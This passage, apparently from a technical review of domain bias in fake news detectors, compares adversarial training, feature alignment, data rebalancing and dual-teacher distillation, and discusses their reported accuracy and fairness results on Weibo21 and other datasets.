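where μ is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the adversary. Standard training software adds gradients instead of subtracting them. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back.

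The two losses can push a single weight in opposite directions. Suppose that raising the weight makes the network respond more strongly to the word "rescue", and that a small increase lowers the label loss by 3 units and the domain loss by 5. With λ = 0.2, the domain term offsets only 1 of the 3 units, so training still raises the weight. With λ = 1, the domain term is larger than the label term, so training lowers the weight even though the word helps to separate fake from real posts.

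In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues increased λ from 0 to 1 during training, because the domain classifier's signal is noisy at first. Their schedule is

λ = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the share of training completed. It gives 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point.

The adversarial method was designed for a different problem, in which one domain has labels and the classifier must work in another that has none. In tests on Amazon product reviews, the classifier was trained on one product category and tested on another, for twelve pairs of categories. The adversary raised accuracy for nine pairs, lowered it for two and left one unchanged. The average gain was 0.2 percentage points with word-count features and about one point with richer features. Without labels from the target domain, the network cannot learn how common positive cases are there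 or which signs of a positive case are particular to that domain. A multi-domain detector has labels in every domain and can learn both, so it could lose more accuracy when training suppresses domain information.

### Detectors with and without the adversary

Li and colleagues trained two published detectors, EANN and EDDFN, with and without their adversaries. They did the same with two small text models built on a frozen BERT, one convolutional (TextCNN-S) and one recurrent (BiGRU-S). Their English dataset combines 21,871 items of celebrity news from GossipCop, 826 political items from PolitiFact and 6,067 items about COVID-19.

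| Data | Detector | F1 without | F1 with | Total disparity without | Total disparity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo21 | EANN | 0.913 | 0.902 | 0.966 | 0.785 |
| Weibo21 | TextCNN-S | 0.914 | 0.886 | 1.122 | 0.753 |
| Weibo21 | BiGRU-S | 0.900 | 0.860 | 1.108 | 0.813 |
| Weibo21 | EDDFN | 0.892 | 0.891 | 1.004 | 1.139 |
| English | EANN | 0.806 | 0.802 | 0.469 | 0.267 |
| English | EDDFN | 0.834 | 0.822 | 0.502 | 0.425 |

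F1 fell in all six comparisons, though by less than 0.001 for EDDFN on Weibo21. Total disparity fell in five. Weibo21's classes are balanced, so F1 moves roughly in step with accuracy. On a test set of about 1,826 posts, a fifth of Weibo21, the adversary would add about 20 errors for EANN, 51 for TextCNN-S and 73 for BiGRU-S. Li and colleagues don't report how much results varied over repeated runs, so the 20 extra errors could be partly chance. The two larger increases are harder to explain that way.

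In TextCNN-S, the adversary made the rates of missed fakes much more similar across domains but did little to even out false alarms. FNED, which measures the differences in missed fakes, fell from 0.716 to 0.372, while FPED, which measures the differences in false alarms, fell only from 0.406 to 0.381. EANN's FNED on Weibo21 also fell more than its FPED, by 0.126 compared with 0.055.

On the English data, whether EANN lost accuracy depends on how one averages F1 across domains. Its F1 rose in each of the three domains, most in politics (from 0.739 to 0.773), but its F1 over all items fell slightly. This can happen because each domain's weight in the overall F1 for a class depends on how many of its items belong to the class and how many the detector assigns to it. If the detector assigns more items to the class in its weaker domains, those domains count for more.

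Label rates may explain why EANN lost less on the English data than on Weibo21. The rates are similar in GossipCop (23.2%) and the COVID-19 data (21.7%), and only PolitiFact, the smallest domain, differs much (45.9%). By the earlier reasoning for Weibo21, demographic parity would force errors on about 1% of the English items and about 12% of the Weibo21 items. EDDFN does not fit this explanation, because it lost more F1 on the English data than on Weibo21.

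### Why EDDFN behaves differently

*Embracing Domain Differences in Fake News* (Silva, Luo and colleagues, 2021) introduced EDDFN, which is designed to keep domain knowledge because it can help identify fakes. EDDFN splits the features into a shared half and a domain-specific half. The adversary acts on the shared half, while a separate loss trains the domain-specific half to reproduce the item's domain. The classifier receives both halves.

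They represent the domain as a list of degrees of membership instead of a single label. To obtain it, they link the users who share a story and the words in its title, find clusters in the resulting network, and measure how strongly each story belongs to each cluster. The full training loss is

prediction loss + reconstruction loss + 10 × domain-specific loss − 5 × domain loss on the shared half.

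The reconstruction loss requires the two halves together to reproduce the original input. Domain information that the adversary removes from one half can therefore move to the other, where the classifier can still use it. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that the domain-specific part weakens the adversary's influence. This would explain why the adversary did not help on Weibo21, but not why Total disparity rose by 0.135. A few misclassified posts in small domains could have caused the increase.

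Silva and colleagues found that removing the adversary lowered F1 from 0.835 to 0.815 on PolitiFact, from 0.836 to 0.829 on GossipCop and from 0.869 to 0.858 on a COVID-19 dataset. This seems to contradict the English result of Li and colleagues, but Silva and colleagues had about a fifth as many items (5,937), and their detector also used data on how stories spread through retweets.

The two studies do agree on PolitiFact, the smallest domain in both. Li and colleagues also measured a higher F1 there with the adversary (0.861 against 0.845), while F1 fell in the two larger domains. A small domain may benefit when the network has to rely on features it can learn from all domains. The evidence is weak, since each gain on PolitiFact amounts to two or three test items.

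### Whether erasing the domain also erases evidence

Li and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to overlap between domains. A news item often belongs partly to several domains, but the adversary uses a single domain label, which doesn't show how relevant each domain is to the item. Their method was meant to break the link between domain and truthfulness, but they found that it also weakened the link between an item's text and its truthfulness.

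A false post might claim that a new drug will double a company's share price. If the post's domain label is Finance, training penalizes any feature that helps identify it as Finance, including a promise of quick profits. That promise may also be the best sign that the post is false. The penalty applies equally to a harmless mention of the stock exchange, because the domain loss depends only on how well a feature reveals the domain.

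Another explanation, from the theory, is that the network loses access to the label rate and so makes more errors on ambiguous posts. If this were the main cause, accuracy should fall most in domains with extreme label rates and hardly at all in Education, where 50.5% of posts are fake. But EANN's adversary lowered F1 in Education from 0.909 to 0.849, the largest loss in any domain, and raised it slightly in Disaster, from 0.868 to 0.876. EDDFN's F1 in Education fell by a similar amount, from 0.909 to 0.857.

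This pattern favours the view that the adversary removed useful evidence. However, a fifth of the Education posts is only about 98, so each loss amounts to five or six posts, and both detectors were tested on the same items. Li and colleagues did not compare the losses on posts that clearly belong to one domain with those on posts that span several, which would test this view directly.

They used t-SNE, a method for visualizing data with many dimensions, to plot in two dimensions the features of a text model trained with an adversary and an additional entropy term. Posts from different domains lay further apart than before the adversarial training. Such plots can distort distances, but this one gives no sign that the training removed domain information. Total disparity still fell, so a fall in that measure is poor evidence that domain information is gone.

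### EANN compared with the theoretical minimum

The error rates that Li and colleagues measured for EANN in Disaster and Finance provide a second check on how much domain information its adversary removed. If the test set has the same label rates as the full dataset, then

error in Disaster = 0.761 × 0.0738 + 0.239 × 0.1756 ≈ 0.098

error in Finance = 0.274 × 0.1644 + 0.726 × 0.0938 ≈ 0.113.

The sum is about 0.21. A detector that flagged the same share of posts in both domains would have a sum of at least 0.487, the gap between the two domains' label rates. The assumption about the test set appears sound, because the rates are consistent with about 122 fake and 34 real posts in Disaster and 73 fake and 192 real posts in Finance, and those counts would also give a sum of about 0.21.

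EANN stays below 0.487 because its predictions still depend on the domain. On the same assumption, it flags about 75% of Disaster posts and 30% of Finance posts, and this gap of 45 percentage points lowers the minimum for the two errors to about 0.04. The features must therefore still carry information about the domain.

EANN removes only some of the domain information and loses 0.011 in F1. Removing all of it would lower F1 far more on this data.

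### Experiments with stronger removal

Parikh and colleagues came closer to full removal, working with demographic groups instead of news domains. Five of their tasks use tables of data about people or communities to predict income (Adult), occupation level (Dutch census), violent crime, credit default or reoffending (COMPAS). The groups in these tasks differ by sex or race. Two further tasks use chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in women and men.

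They deliberately varied the label rates in the tabular data, using the natural rates, equalized rates, and the rates after removing 50% or 75% of the positive cases from the group with fewer of them. In the Dutch census, for instance, removing half lowered the share of women with high-level occupations in the training data from 33% to 20%, compared with 62% for men. For the X-rays, they removed half of the positive cases among women.

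The researchers mainly aligned the features with fair normalizing flows, which learn a reversible mapping for each group so that the mapped features have similar distributions across groups. One version aligns the groups as a whole (marginal invariance), and the other aligns them separately among positive and negative cases (class-conditional invariance). The tabular experiments consisted of 1,800 training runs.

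Predictive performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results below are averages over three runs on the data with half of one group's positives removed. "Ordinary" means training without alignment, and the equalized odds gap is the difference in error rates between the groups.

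| Task | Label-rate gap | AUROC: ordinary / marginal / class-conditional | Equalized odds gap: ordinary / marginal / class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Occupation (Dutch) | 0.42 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Violent crime | 0.54 | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Credit default | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
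| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.30 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| Edema | 0.10 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.08 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

Marginal alignment lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular datasets, while class-conditional alignment lowered it by at most 0.03. For Dutch occupations, accuracy was 82% with ordinary training, 64% with marginal alignment and 81% with class-conditional alignment. The losses from marginal alignment tend to be larger where label rates differ more between domains, as the theory predicts, and none of the 2,040 evaluations fell below the theoretical minimum error.

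That minimum accounts for only part of the error. At the natural rates, the label-rate gap in the Dutch data is about 0.30, and after marginal alignment the two groups' shares of positive predictions differed by 0.01. Their error rates therefore had to add up to at least about 0.29, but they added up to 0.70. The alignment evidently discarded much more information than it needed to in order to equalize the shares of positive predictions.

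Marginal alignment also widened the equalized odds gap in four of the five tabular tasks. Probes, separate classifiers trained to recover the group from the finished features, help explain why. For Dutch occupations, the best probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.52, close to chance, over the whole population, but rose from 0.77 to 0.79 among people with the same label. The two kinds of invariance conflict here, and that conflict increases the difference in error rates between groups.

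The results for class-conditional alignment need some caution because Parikh and colleagues' run-by-run figures for the same setting do not match their averages. For Adult, the individual runs have equalized odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48, which would be worse than ordinary training, while the reported average is 0.08. The AUROC losses in these runs are 0.03 to 0.05, still smaller than those under marginal alignment, so the finding about accuracy holds either way. The improvement in equalized odds on tabular data is less certain, although the X-ray experiments independently support an improvement, with gaps that fell from about 0.10 to 0.02 or less.

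The equalized odds gap also depends on the classification threshold. In the Adult data, marginal alignment gave a gap of 0.40 at the threshold chosen on validation data but only 0.06 at the usual 0.5. At 0.5, the classifier predicted few positives in either group, which left little room for a difference.

On the X-rays, moderate alignment worked better than strong alignment. At half strength, marginal alignment reduced the equalized odds gap from 0.102 to 0.019 for edema and from 0.092 to 0.010 for cardiomegaly, while AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.004. Close to full strength, the gaps grew again to about 0.05. This is probably because the first part of the alignment removes differences in error rates, while the rest creates new ones by making the shares of positive predictions more similar.

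### How much information remains

Even the strongest alignment did not remove all information about the group. On the tables, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58 after marginal alignment. On the X-rays, they still reached 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. Accuracy on the X-rays may therefore have fallen only slightly both because label rates differed little between groups and because some group information remained.

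Ordinary domain-adversarial training removed almost no information about the patient's sex from the X-ray features. Parikh and colleagues tried eight adversary strengths, with five runs each. In the version they report, probes could still recover sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. Its diagnostic AUROC was 0.842 for both diseases, about the same as with ordinary training, and its equalized odds gaps were only 0.03 to 0.04. An adversary that worked within each class left as much information about sex in the features and had larger gaps, of 0.07 to 0.08.

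A domain classifier's failure is weak evidence that domain information has been removed, because a new classifier trained on the same features may still find it. The result also depends on the type of probe. In a smaller study of 51 configurations for edema, with one run each, some methods reduced the performance of linear probes to chance, while nonlinear probes still recovered the patient's sex with an AUROC above 0.8.

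Methods that withstood stronger probes lost more diagnostic performance. Obliviator, which erases a chosen attribute from already learned features, reduced the best probe's score to between 0.500 and 0.514, but the diagnostic AUROC fell from 0.840 to between 0.749 and 0.759. A penalty on the distance between the groups' feature distributions also passed the test in one of five settings, and its diagnostic AUROC was at most 0.819 in all five. A model that gave every patient the same output also passed, with a diagnostic AUROC of 0.5.

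## What happens when the imbalance itself is changed

Domain-adversarial training and feature alignment change what the network learns from the training data, but not the data themselves. If imbalanced data cause domain bias, changing the data should also reduce it. Researchers have tried this by collecting more examples, discarding some, generating artificial ones and weighting examples differently. The effect on accuracy depends on which imbalance they changed and whether the test data changed too.

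### Weibo_Balanced

Feng and colleagues built the dataset Weibo_Balanced from Weibo21. They searched Weibo for keywords typical of underrepresented domains, which added 5,314 posts, and randomly removed 988 posts from the Society domain. They accepted a new post's domain label if at least eight of ten experts agreed on it. Weibo_Balanced has 13,400 posts, and its largest domain is 1.27 times the size of its smallest, compared with 11.08 times in Weibo21.

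The table compares three detectors on the two datasets. EGMD, Feng and colleagues' detector, gives domains their own normalization and expert networks. DAMMFND, from 2025, tries to separate domain-specific from shared information.

| Detector | Accuracy: Weibo21 / Balanced | Worst-domain accuracy: Weibo21 / Balanced | Total disparity: Weibo21 / Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGMD | 91.63% / 92.80% | 89.66% / 90.57% | 0.542 / 0.338 |
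| DAMMFND | 91.58% / 91.34% | 86.96% / 85.00% | 0.930 / 0.929 |
| MMDFND | 88.65% / 91.56% | 75.00% / 89.74% | 1.586 / 1.151 |

EGMD and MMDFND became more accurate and more even across domains, while DAMMFND hardly changed. Feng and colleagues conclude that unequal domain sizes are a major cause of domain bias, and that balanced data help only if the detector can also avoid domain-specific shortcuts. MMDFND's results fit the second claim poorly. Its performance was the least even of the three on Weibo21, yet its Total disparity fell by 0.43, about twice as much as EGMD's.

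The new dataset does not isolate the effect of size, because the label rates changed too.

| Domain | Posts: Weibo21 / Balanced | Label rate: Weibo21 / Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 236 / 1,282 | 39% / 20% |
| Military | 339 / 1,382 | 65% / 24% |
| Education | 491 / 1,473 | 51% / 37% |
| Disaster | 775 / 1,588 | 76% / 55% |
| Politics | 850 / 1,614 | 64% / 51% |
| Health | 1,000 / 1,524 | 52% / 57% |
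| Finance | 1,321 / 1,463 | 27% / 29% |
| Entertainment | 1,447 / 1,447 | 30% / 30% |
| Society | 2,615 / 1,627 | 54% / 56% |

Of the 1,043 new Military posts, 940 are real, so adding them turned a mostly fake domain into a mostly real one. A detector that relies on label rates should therefore raise too many false alarms in the old Military domain and miss too many fakes in the new one. Feng and colleagues report only accuracy for each domain, so their results can't be used to check whether this happened.

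The domain also gives less information about the label in Weibo_Balanced than in Weibo21. In Weibo21, guessing the more common label in each domain is right for 62% of posts, 11 percentage points better than calling every post real. In Weibo_Balanced, the same method is right for 64% of posts, only 4 points better than calling every post real. Part of the improvement in evenness may come from this weaker link and part from having 48% more data.

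Label rates still differ widely between domains in Weibo_Balanced, which may explain the remaining errors. No domain is more than 57% fake, but Science and Military are less than a quarter fake, so detectors should differ between domains mainly in how many fakes they miss. This holds for MMDFND and DAMMFND, where differences in false negative rate (FNR) make up more than 70% of Total disparity, but not for EGMD.

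Feng and colleagues also replaced the test set, which changes the amount of sampling noise in the disparity scores. Noise alone would give the perfectly even detector described earlier an expected Total disparity of about 0.46 on a fifth of Weibo21 but only about 0.32 on a fifth of Weibo_Balanced, because no domain there has very few test posts. Their test sets may be smaller than a fifth, which would raise both figures. Either way, lower noise could explain much of EGMD's fall from 0.542 to 0.338, but MMDFND's fall is too large to explain this way.

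Discarding data also confounds group size with label rate. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes a test on mortgage data in which records were randomly removed from the larger group until both groups were the same size. This also changed the overall share of positive outcomes, because the groups had different outcome rates. A cleaner experiment would vary one imbalance, hold the other fixed and use the same test set throughout.

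### Varying size and label rate separately

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ran such an experiment on simulated data in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*. They trained a logistic regression on two groups, A and B, and tested it on 5,000 cases for each combination of group and label. They measured unevenness as the gap between the groups' true positive rates, which equals the gap between their false negative rates.

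One experiment varied the label rate by keeping 3,000 training cases in each group and reducing the positives in group B from 1,500 to 30. Predictive performance fell steadily as the positives were reduced. The gap between the groups grew at first but narrowed when B had the fewest positives, because the classifier was by then missing more positives in both groups, which is another case of levelling down.

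To vary group size, the simulation kept half of each group positive and shrank group B from 3,000 cases to 60, while enlarging group A to keep the total at 6,000. The gap between the groups generally grew, but predictive performance stayed comparatively stable. In this simulation, unequal group sizes mainly made errors less even across the groups, while unequal label rates also reduced accuracy.

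Under their theory, with unlimited training data, enlarging B raises the estimated odds that an item is positive only if items with the same features are more likely to be positive in B than in A. If the same wording were equally suspicious in Finance and Science news, adding Science posts would not move the ideal decision boundary, but it could still help a real detector, which learns from a limited number of posts.

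Evening out the label rates moves the boundary in a more predictable way. Suppose a developer adds fake Finance posts until Finance has the same label rate as Disaster, and the classifier sees only the text. Ma and colleagues prove that the log-odds of a post being fake then rise by

log(1 + (odds ratio − 1) × Finance's share of similar fakes).

The odds ratio, which is Disaster's original fake-to-real ratio divided by Finance's, is about 8.5. If all the fake posts with a given wording originally came from Finance, the log-odds that a post with that wording is fake rise by 2.1. If half did, they rise by 1.6, even for posts in Disaster. Adding data to one domain can therefore change the verdicts in another.

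Reweighting the training data can produce the same shift without adding or removing examples. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) studies weights that make group and label independent in the training data. For a well-specified logistic regression that includes group as a feature, these weights shift the predicted log-odds in each group by the overall log-odds of the label minus the group's own. On Weibo21, that would lower the log-odds of every Disaster post by about 1.2 and raise those of every Finance post by about 0.9. Both domains would then have almost the same threshold for the evidence, as in the earlier example with a single threshold at zero.

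Small domains with high label rates, such as Disaster, lose the most true positives from this shift. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets in which a fifth of the people belonged to a group with a label rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for the rest. The weights raised the smaller group's false negative rate (FNR) from 30.7% to 36.8%, which accounted for about three quarters of the narrowing of the FNR gap. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points because the evidence in these datasets was strong, so few cases were ambiguous enough for the shift to change their predicted label.

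### From biased to reversed training data

Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, had earlier varied the training data over a wider range, using real texts and a fixed test set. They compared ordinary training with eight debiasing methods. To create each training set, they mixed the original distribution P with a balanced one, Q:

new distribution = (1 − α) × P + α × Q.

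The data keep their original bias at α = 0, are balanced at α = 1, and have the reverse bias at α = 2. In a collection of online biographies, for example, 90% of the nurses are women, and this share becomes 50% at α = 1 and 10% at α = 2. If the formula gives a negative share, Han and colleagues set it to zero and rescale the other shares. They then draw texts with replacement until the training set has the required mix.

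One version of Q balances the groups within each class but leaves the class sizes alone, so half of the nurses are women but nurses are as common as before. The other version also makes all classes the same size.

Han and colleagues' task was to predict whether a tweet is happy or sad, with African American English and Standard American English as the groups. When the two classes were equally common, most debiasing methods performed well even if dialect and sentiment were strongly linked. The methods' results diverged when they made 90% of the training tweets happy and also varied the strength of that link. In one such training set, 72% of the tweets were happy and in Standard American English, while only 2% were sad and in that dialect.

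Two methods stayed accurate when both the sentiment classes and the dialects were imbalanced. One weights each tweet by the inverse frequency of its combination of dialect and sentiment, and the other penalizes any combination whose loss differs from the average. Both correct for class and dialect together. Downsampling discards tweets until the dialects are balanced within each class, but leaves the classes as unequal as before. It also kept results even across dialects, but was less accurate.

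Adversarial training was more sensitive to the double imbalance. Its adversary does not use the class and can learn poorly when one group is rare. *FairSplit* (2026) reports a similar weakness on face images when one group made up 5% of the training data. Adversarial training had an equalized odds gap of 73.3 points, compared with 79.3 for ordinary training. The paper's own method reduced the gap to 7.1, but its average precision was 80.7% instead of 84.1%. All methods kept settings chosen for less skewed data, so a retuned adversary might have done better.

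The effect of debiasing on accuracy depended on the test set. The tweet test set contains equal numbers of every combination of dialect and sentiment. After training on the original, biased tweets, all eight debiasing methods were more accurate on it (73.2% to 76.0%) than ordinary training (72.5%). Their fairness scores, which are 100 minus the gap in true positive rates, were also higher, at 82.0 to 90.7 compared with 60.8. Associating dialect with sentiment does not help classify these test tweets, so removing the association did not reduce accuracy.

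The biographies gave a different result because their test set kept the old proportions. Moving from α = 0 to α = 1 made the classifiers fairer but did not improve overall accuracy, and moving to α = 2 reduced accuracy sharply. In the full training data, professors account for about 30% of the biographies and rappers for less than 0.4%. A classifier trained on equal numbers of each occupation no longer favours "professor" when a biography is ambiguous. It therefore makes more mistakes on professors, who make up much of the test set, and fewer on rare occupations, which hardly affect the average. Training on reversed proportions makes the classifier favour the rare occupations.

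An exactly balanced dataset was not always the fairest either. With ordinary training on the tweets, results were more even across the groups when 40% of the happy tweets were in African American English than when 50% were. Balancing the number of items does not account for how hard each group's items are to classify.

### When positive cases are also rare

Fake posts make up about half of Weibo21, but in many applications the positive class is rare in every group. In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) call a dataset doubly imbalanced if both its labels and its groups are imbalanced. Their main example is a training set of 900,000 artificial bank account applications modelled on real data. Only 1.1% are fraudulent, and 4.3% come from customers aged 50 or over.

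They first balanced the age groups within both the fraudulent and the honest records, but left fraud at 1.1%. "Honest" was still the more likely label for almost any applicant, so logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine predicted no fraud at all and were 99% accurate. Only naive Bayes, a simpler classifier, still detected some fraud.

When Yalcin and colleagues instead made half of each age group fraudulent and left the group sizes unequal, all four classifiers detected at least 73% of the fraud. To measure evenness, they divide the share of older customers flagged as fraudulent by the share of younger ones, and accept ratios between 0.8 and 1.2. Logistic regression and the support vector machine exceeded this range, at 1.31 and 1.27. Balancing the group sizes as well lowered their ratios to 1.20 and 1.17, but slightly raised those of the other two classifiers. Balancing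 labels alone still did much better than balancing group sizes alone.

The reported precision of these classifiers, 76% to 82%, is misleading. It is consistent only with a test set that is about half fraudulent, although Yalcin and colleagues say theirs kept the original proportions. At a fraud rate of 1.1%, the same error rates would give logistic regression trained on the fully balanced data a precision of about 4%, meaning that roughly 27 of every 28 customers it flagged would be honest.

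### Searching for a partial balance

Because full balancing produces so many false alarms, Yalcin and colleagues looked for a compromise. Three settings between 0 and 1 determine the training sample:

- The group setting moves the share of the smaller group from its original value towards one half.
- The label setting does the same for the share of fraudulent records.
- The ratio setting makes the groups' shares of honest records more alike.

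For example, a group setting of 0.5 raises a 10% share to 30%. Together, the settings fix the proportions of all four combinations of group and label. The program draws the same number of records for every choice of settings, so sample size does not affect the comparison.

It then trains and tests a classifier for each combination of settings in steps of 0.1, and searches again in steps of 0.01 around the five best. The search also tunes the classification threshold. The score adds two losses. One is the distance of the flagging ratio from 1, and the other is 1 minus the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). MCC measures the correlation between predictions and true labels, and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. A classifier that ignores fraud can have high accuracy, but not a high MCC.

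The best settings varied widely between classifiers. The random forest did best with fully balanced labels and almost unchanged group sizes, while logistic regression did best with the original label rate and much more equal groups. Logistic regression could still detect some fraud because the search had also moved its threshold.

The search also estimates a Pareto frontier for each classifier. For logistic regression on the bank data, the frontier runs from an MCC of about 0.13 with nearly equal flagging to 0.22 with a ratio 0.6 away from 1, and even an MCC of 0.22 is weak for fraud detection. The random forest reached an MCC of 0.26 with nearly equal flagging on 15,420 vehicle insurance claims, but only 0.13 on 307,511 credit records. Yalcin and colleagues found wide frontiers for the random forest on both the insurance and credit data, which they regard as a sign of flexibility.

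Larger tests show that the frontiers are too optimistic. For the bank data, the search used 5,000 records, and each test part had only 1,000. About 11 of those would be fraudulent, and 43 would come from older customers. After the finer search, all five classifiers had ratios between 0.93 and 1.01 on these small tests, but the ratios fell to between 0.51 and 0.78 on a test set of about 100,000. In the larger tests on the other data, the random forest kept ratios of 0.92 on the insurance claims and 0.95 on the credit records. The support vector machine also had one of the widest frontiers on the credit data, but its ratio on the larger test was 2.68 and its MCC was below zero.

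Equal flagging rates, or demographic parity, are also a questionable target. Even a perfect detector would violate parity on the bank data, because older customers' applications are about 3.5 times as likely to be fraudulent. Naive Bayes once achieved a flagging-rate ratio of exactly 1.000 by flagging nearly everyone, with an accuracy of 11%.

### The limits of balancing and the cost of discarding data

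Balancing changes how often each kind of item appears in training, but not what those items look like. If fake Science posts resemble real ones more closely than fake Military posts do, they will be harder to detect even with equal numbers of each. In a simulation with both imbalances, Ma and colleagues added artificial cases, interpolated between real ones, to the smaller combinations of group and label until all four were the same size. This reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.280 to 0.214 and raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 61.9% to 75.6%. Using cross-validation to choose how many artificial cases to add reduced the gap further, to 0.145, with an accuracy of 75.3%.

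On real reoffending data, with the test set kept at its original proportions, full balancing was sometimes less accurate than no balancing, even with thresholds tuned for each group. Choosing the amounts of artificial data separately avoided this loss. Artificial cases also depend on the real ones they imitate, and the results became unstable when a group had very few real cases.

Discarding data avoids the risk of unrealistic artificial items and can work surprisingly well. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that discarding or reweighting items matched specialized methods on standard tests of worst-group accuracy. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a mathematical explanation of why discarding helps classifiers that place their boundary midway between the nearest items of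 two classes. If the items follow a bell curve, a larger class has more extreme items, which push the boundary towards the smaller class. Discarding items from the larger class moves the boundary back. If the distributions have no tails, discarding does not change the worst-group error.

Downsampling does much more harm when one combination of group and label is very small, because all the others must be cut to the same size. Yalcin and colleagues had only 1,332 fraudulent records from older customers, so their fully balanced sample could contain at most 5,328 of the 900,000 training records. When Han and colleagues downsampled a set of 2,883 Facebook posts rated for emotional arousal, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings fell from 0.63 to zero.

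How much of Weibo21 a developer would lose depends on which imbalance they remove. In the version that Feng and colleagues used, discarding posts until every domain is half fake would keep 6,852 of the 9,074 posts, or 76%. Making the domains equally large as well would keep only 1,674 posts, or 18%, because Science has just 93 fake posts and every domain would have to be cut to 93 fake and 93 real.

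## Training one model from a debiased teacher and an accurate teacher

Adversarial training makes error rates more even but lowers F1, and fully balancing Weibo21 means discarding most of its posts. Li and colleagues designed the Dual-Teacher De-biasing Distillation framework (ICDE 2024) to keep all the data and avoid most of the loss in accuracy. It trains one detector to imitate two others.

This kind of training is called distillation. A student model learns to reproduce the outputs or features of a teacher model, usually because the teacher is too large or slow to deploy. Here the two teachers have opposite strengths. One has fairly even error rates but is less accurate, and the other is accurate but uneven. Training has four steps:

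1. Train a network with the student's architecture adversarially. This is the debiased teacher.
2. Take a published multi-domain detector, either MDFEND or M3FEND, trained on the same task. This is the accurate teacher.
3. Freeze the weights of both teachers.
4. Train the student on the ordinary labels and on both teachers' outputs, adjusting the weight of each teacher from the second epoch (pass through the training data) onwards.

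After training, only the student is needed. The main student, TextCNN-S, has 7.71 million trainable parameters, compared with 11.36 million in M3FEND.

### The entropy term in the debiased teacher

Li and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training led the network to a shortcut. It learned features that a domain shares with its closest neighbours and ignored what it has in common with the rest. They therefore added a term based on entropy, which measures how undecided the domain classifier is:

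teacher's loss = label loss + α × domain loss + β × Σ p_d log p_d.

Here p_d is the probability that the domain classifier assigns to domain d. With nine domains, the sum is −2.20 if every domain has the same probability and 0 if one domain has probability 1. Lowering the sum therefore makes the classifier's predictions less certain. Li and colleagues set β to 0.2α. As before, the feature extractor is trained to raise the domain loss, while the domain classifier is trained to lower it.

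Suppose the domain classifier assigns a Finance post 5% to Finance and 95% to Society. The domain loss is −log 0.05, or 3.00. If it instead assigns one ninth to each domain, the loss is only 2.20. The feature extractor therefore gains 0.80α more by making the post look like Society news than by making its domain unrecognizable. The entropy sum is −0.20 in the first case and −2.20 in the second. Multiplied by 0.2α, this difference reduces the advantage of the shortcut to 0.40α but does not remove it.

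This calculation assumes that the feature extractor lowers the entropy sum, but the formula does not show where the gradient changes sign. If both domain terms passed through the same gradient reversal layer, the extractor would raise the sum, and the term would encourage the shortcut.

In the experiments, the entropy term improved both F1 and Total disparity. For TextCNN-S, F1 rose from 0.886 to 0.897 and Total disparity fell from 0.753 to 0.676. For BiGRU-S, the recurrent student, F1 rose from 0.860 to 0.874 and Total disparity fell from 0.813 to 0.796. With the term, each network regained more than a third of the F1 it had lost through adversarial training.

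The reason it helped is less clear. Li and colleagues' plot of this network's features shows the domains more widely separated. They attribute this to the network concentrating on the most relevant domains, but they had added the entropy term to prevent that concentration.

### Copying distances between posts

Li and colleagues reason that bias appears in how a network arranges posts relative to one another. The student therefore copies the distances between posts from the debiased teacher. For each pair of posts i and j, both networks compute

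M_ij = ‖f_i − f_j‖²,

the squared distance between the posts' features.

In the debiased teacher, the squared distance from a fake Finance post might be 1 to a fake Disaster post and 4 to a real Finance post. A student that groups posts by subject might have these distances reversed. To match the teacher, it must move the two fake posts closer together and the real post further from the fake Finance post.

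A softmax function converts each row of distances into shares that add up to 100%. For the fake Finance post, the teacher's distances to itself, the fake Disaster post and the real Finance post are 0, 1 and 4, which become 1.7%, 4.7% and 93.6%. The most distant post has the largest share, so the student mainly learns which posts to keep apart. Dividing the distances by a temperature τ of 4 before applying the softmax gives 20%, 26% and 54%, so nearer posts count for more. The loss is

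distance loss = τ² × KL(teacher's shares, student's shares).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The factor τ² compensates for the weaker training signal at higher temperatures. Li and colleagues' printed formula divides by τ after the softmax, which would rescale the shares without evening them out. They probably meant to divide before the softmax, as is usual.

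The student doesn't have to reproduce the teacher's features exactly, because rotating or shifting all the features together doesn't change the distances between them. Li and colleagues still gave the debiased teacher the same architecture as the student, because they considered the arrangement of features hard to transfer between very different networks.

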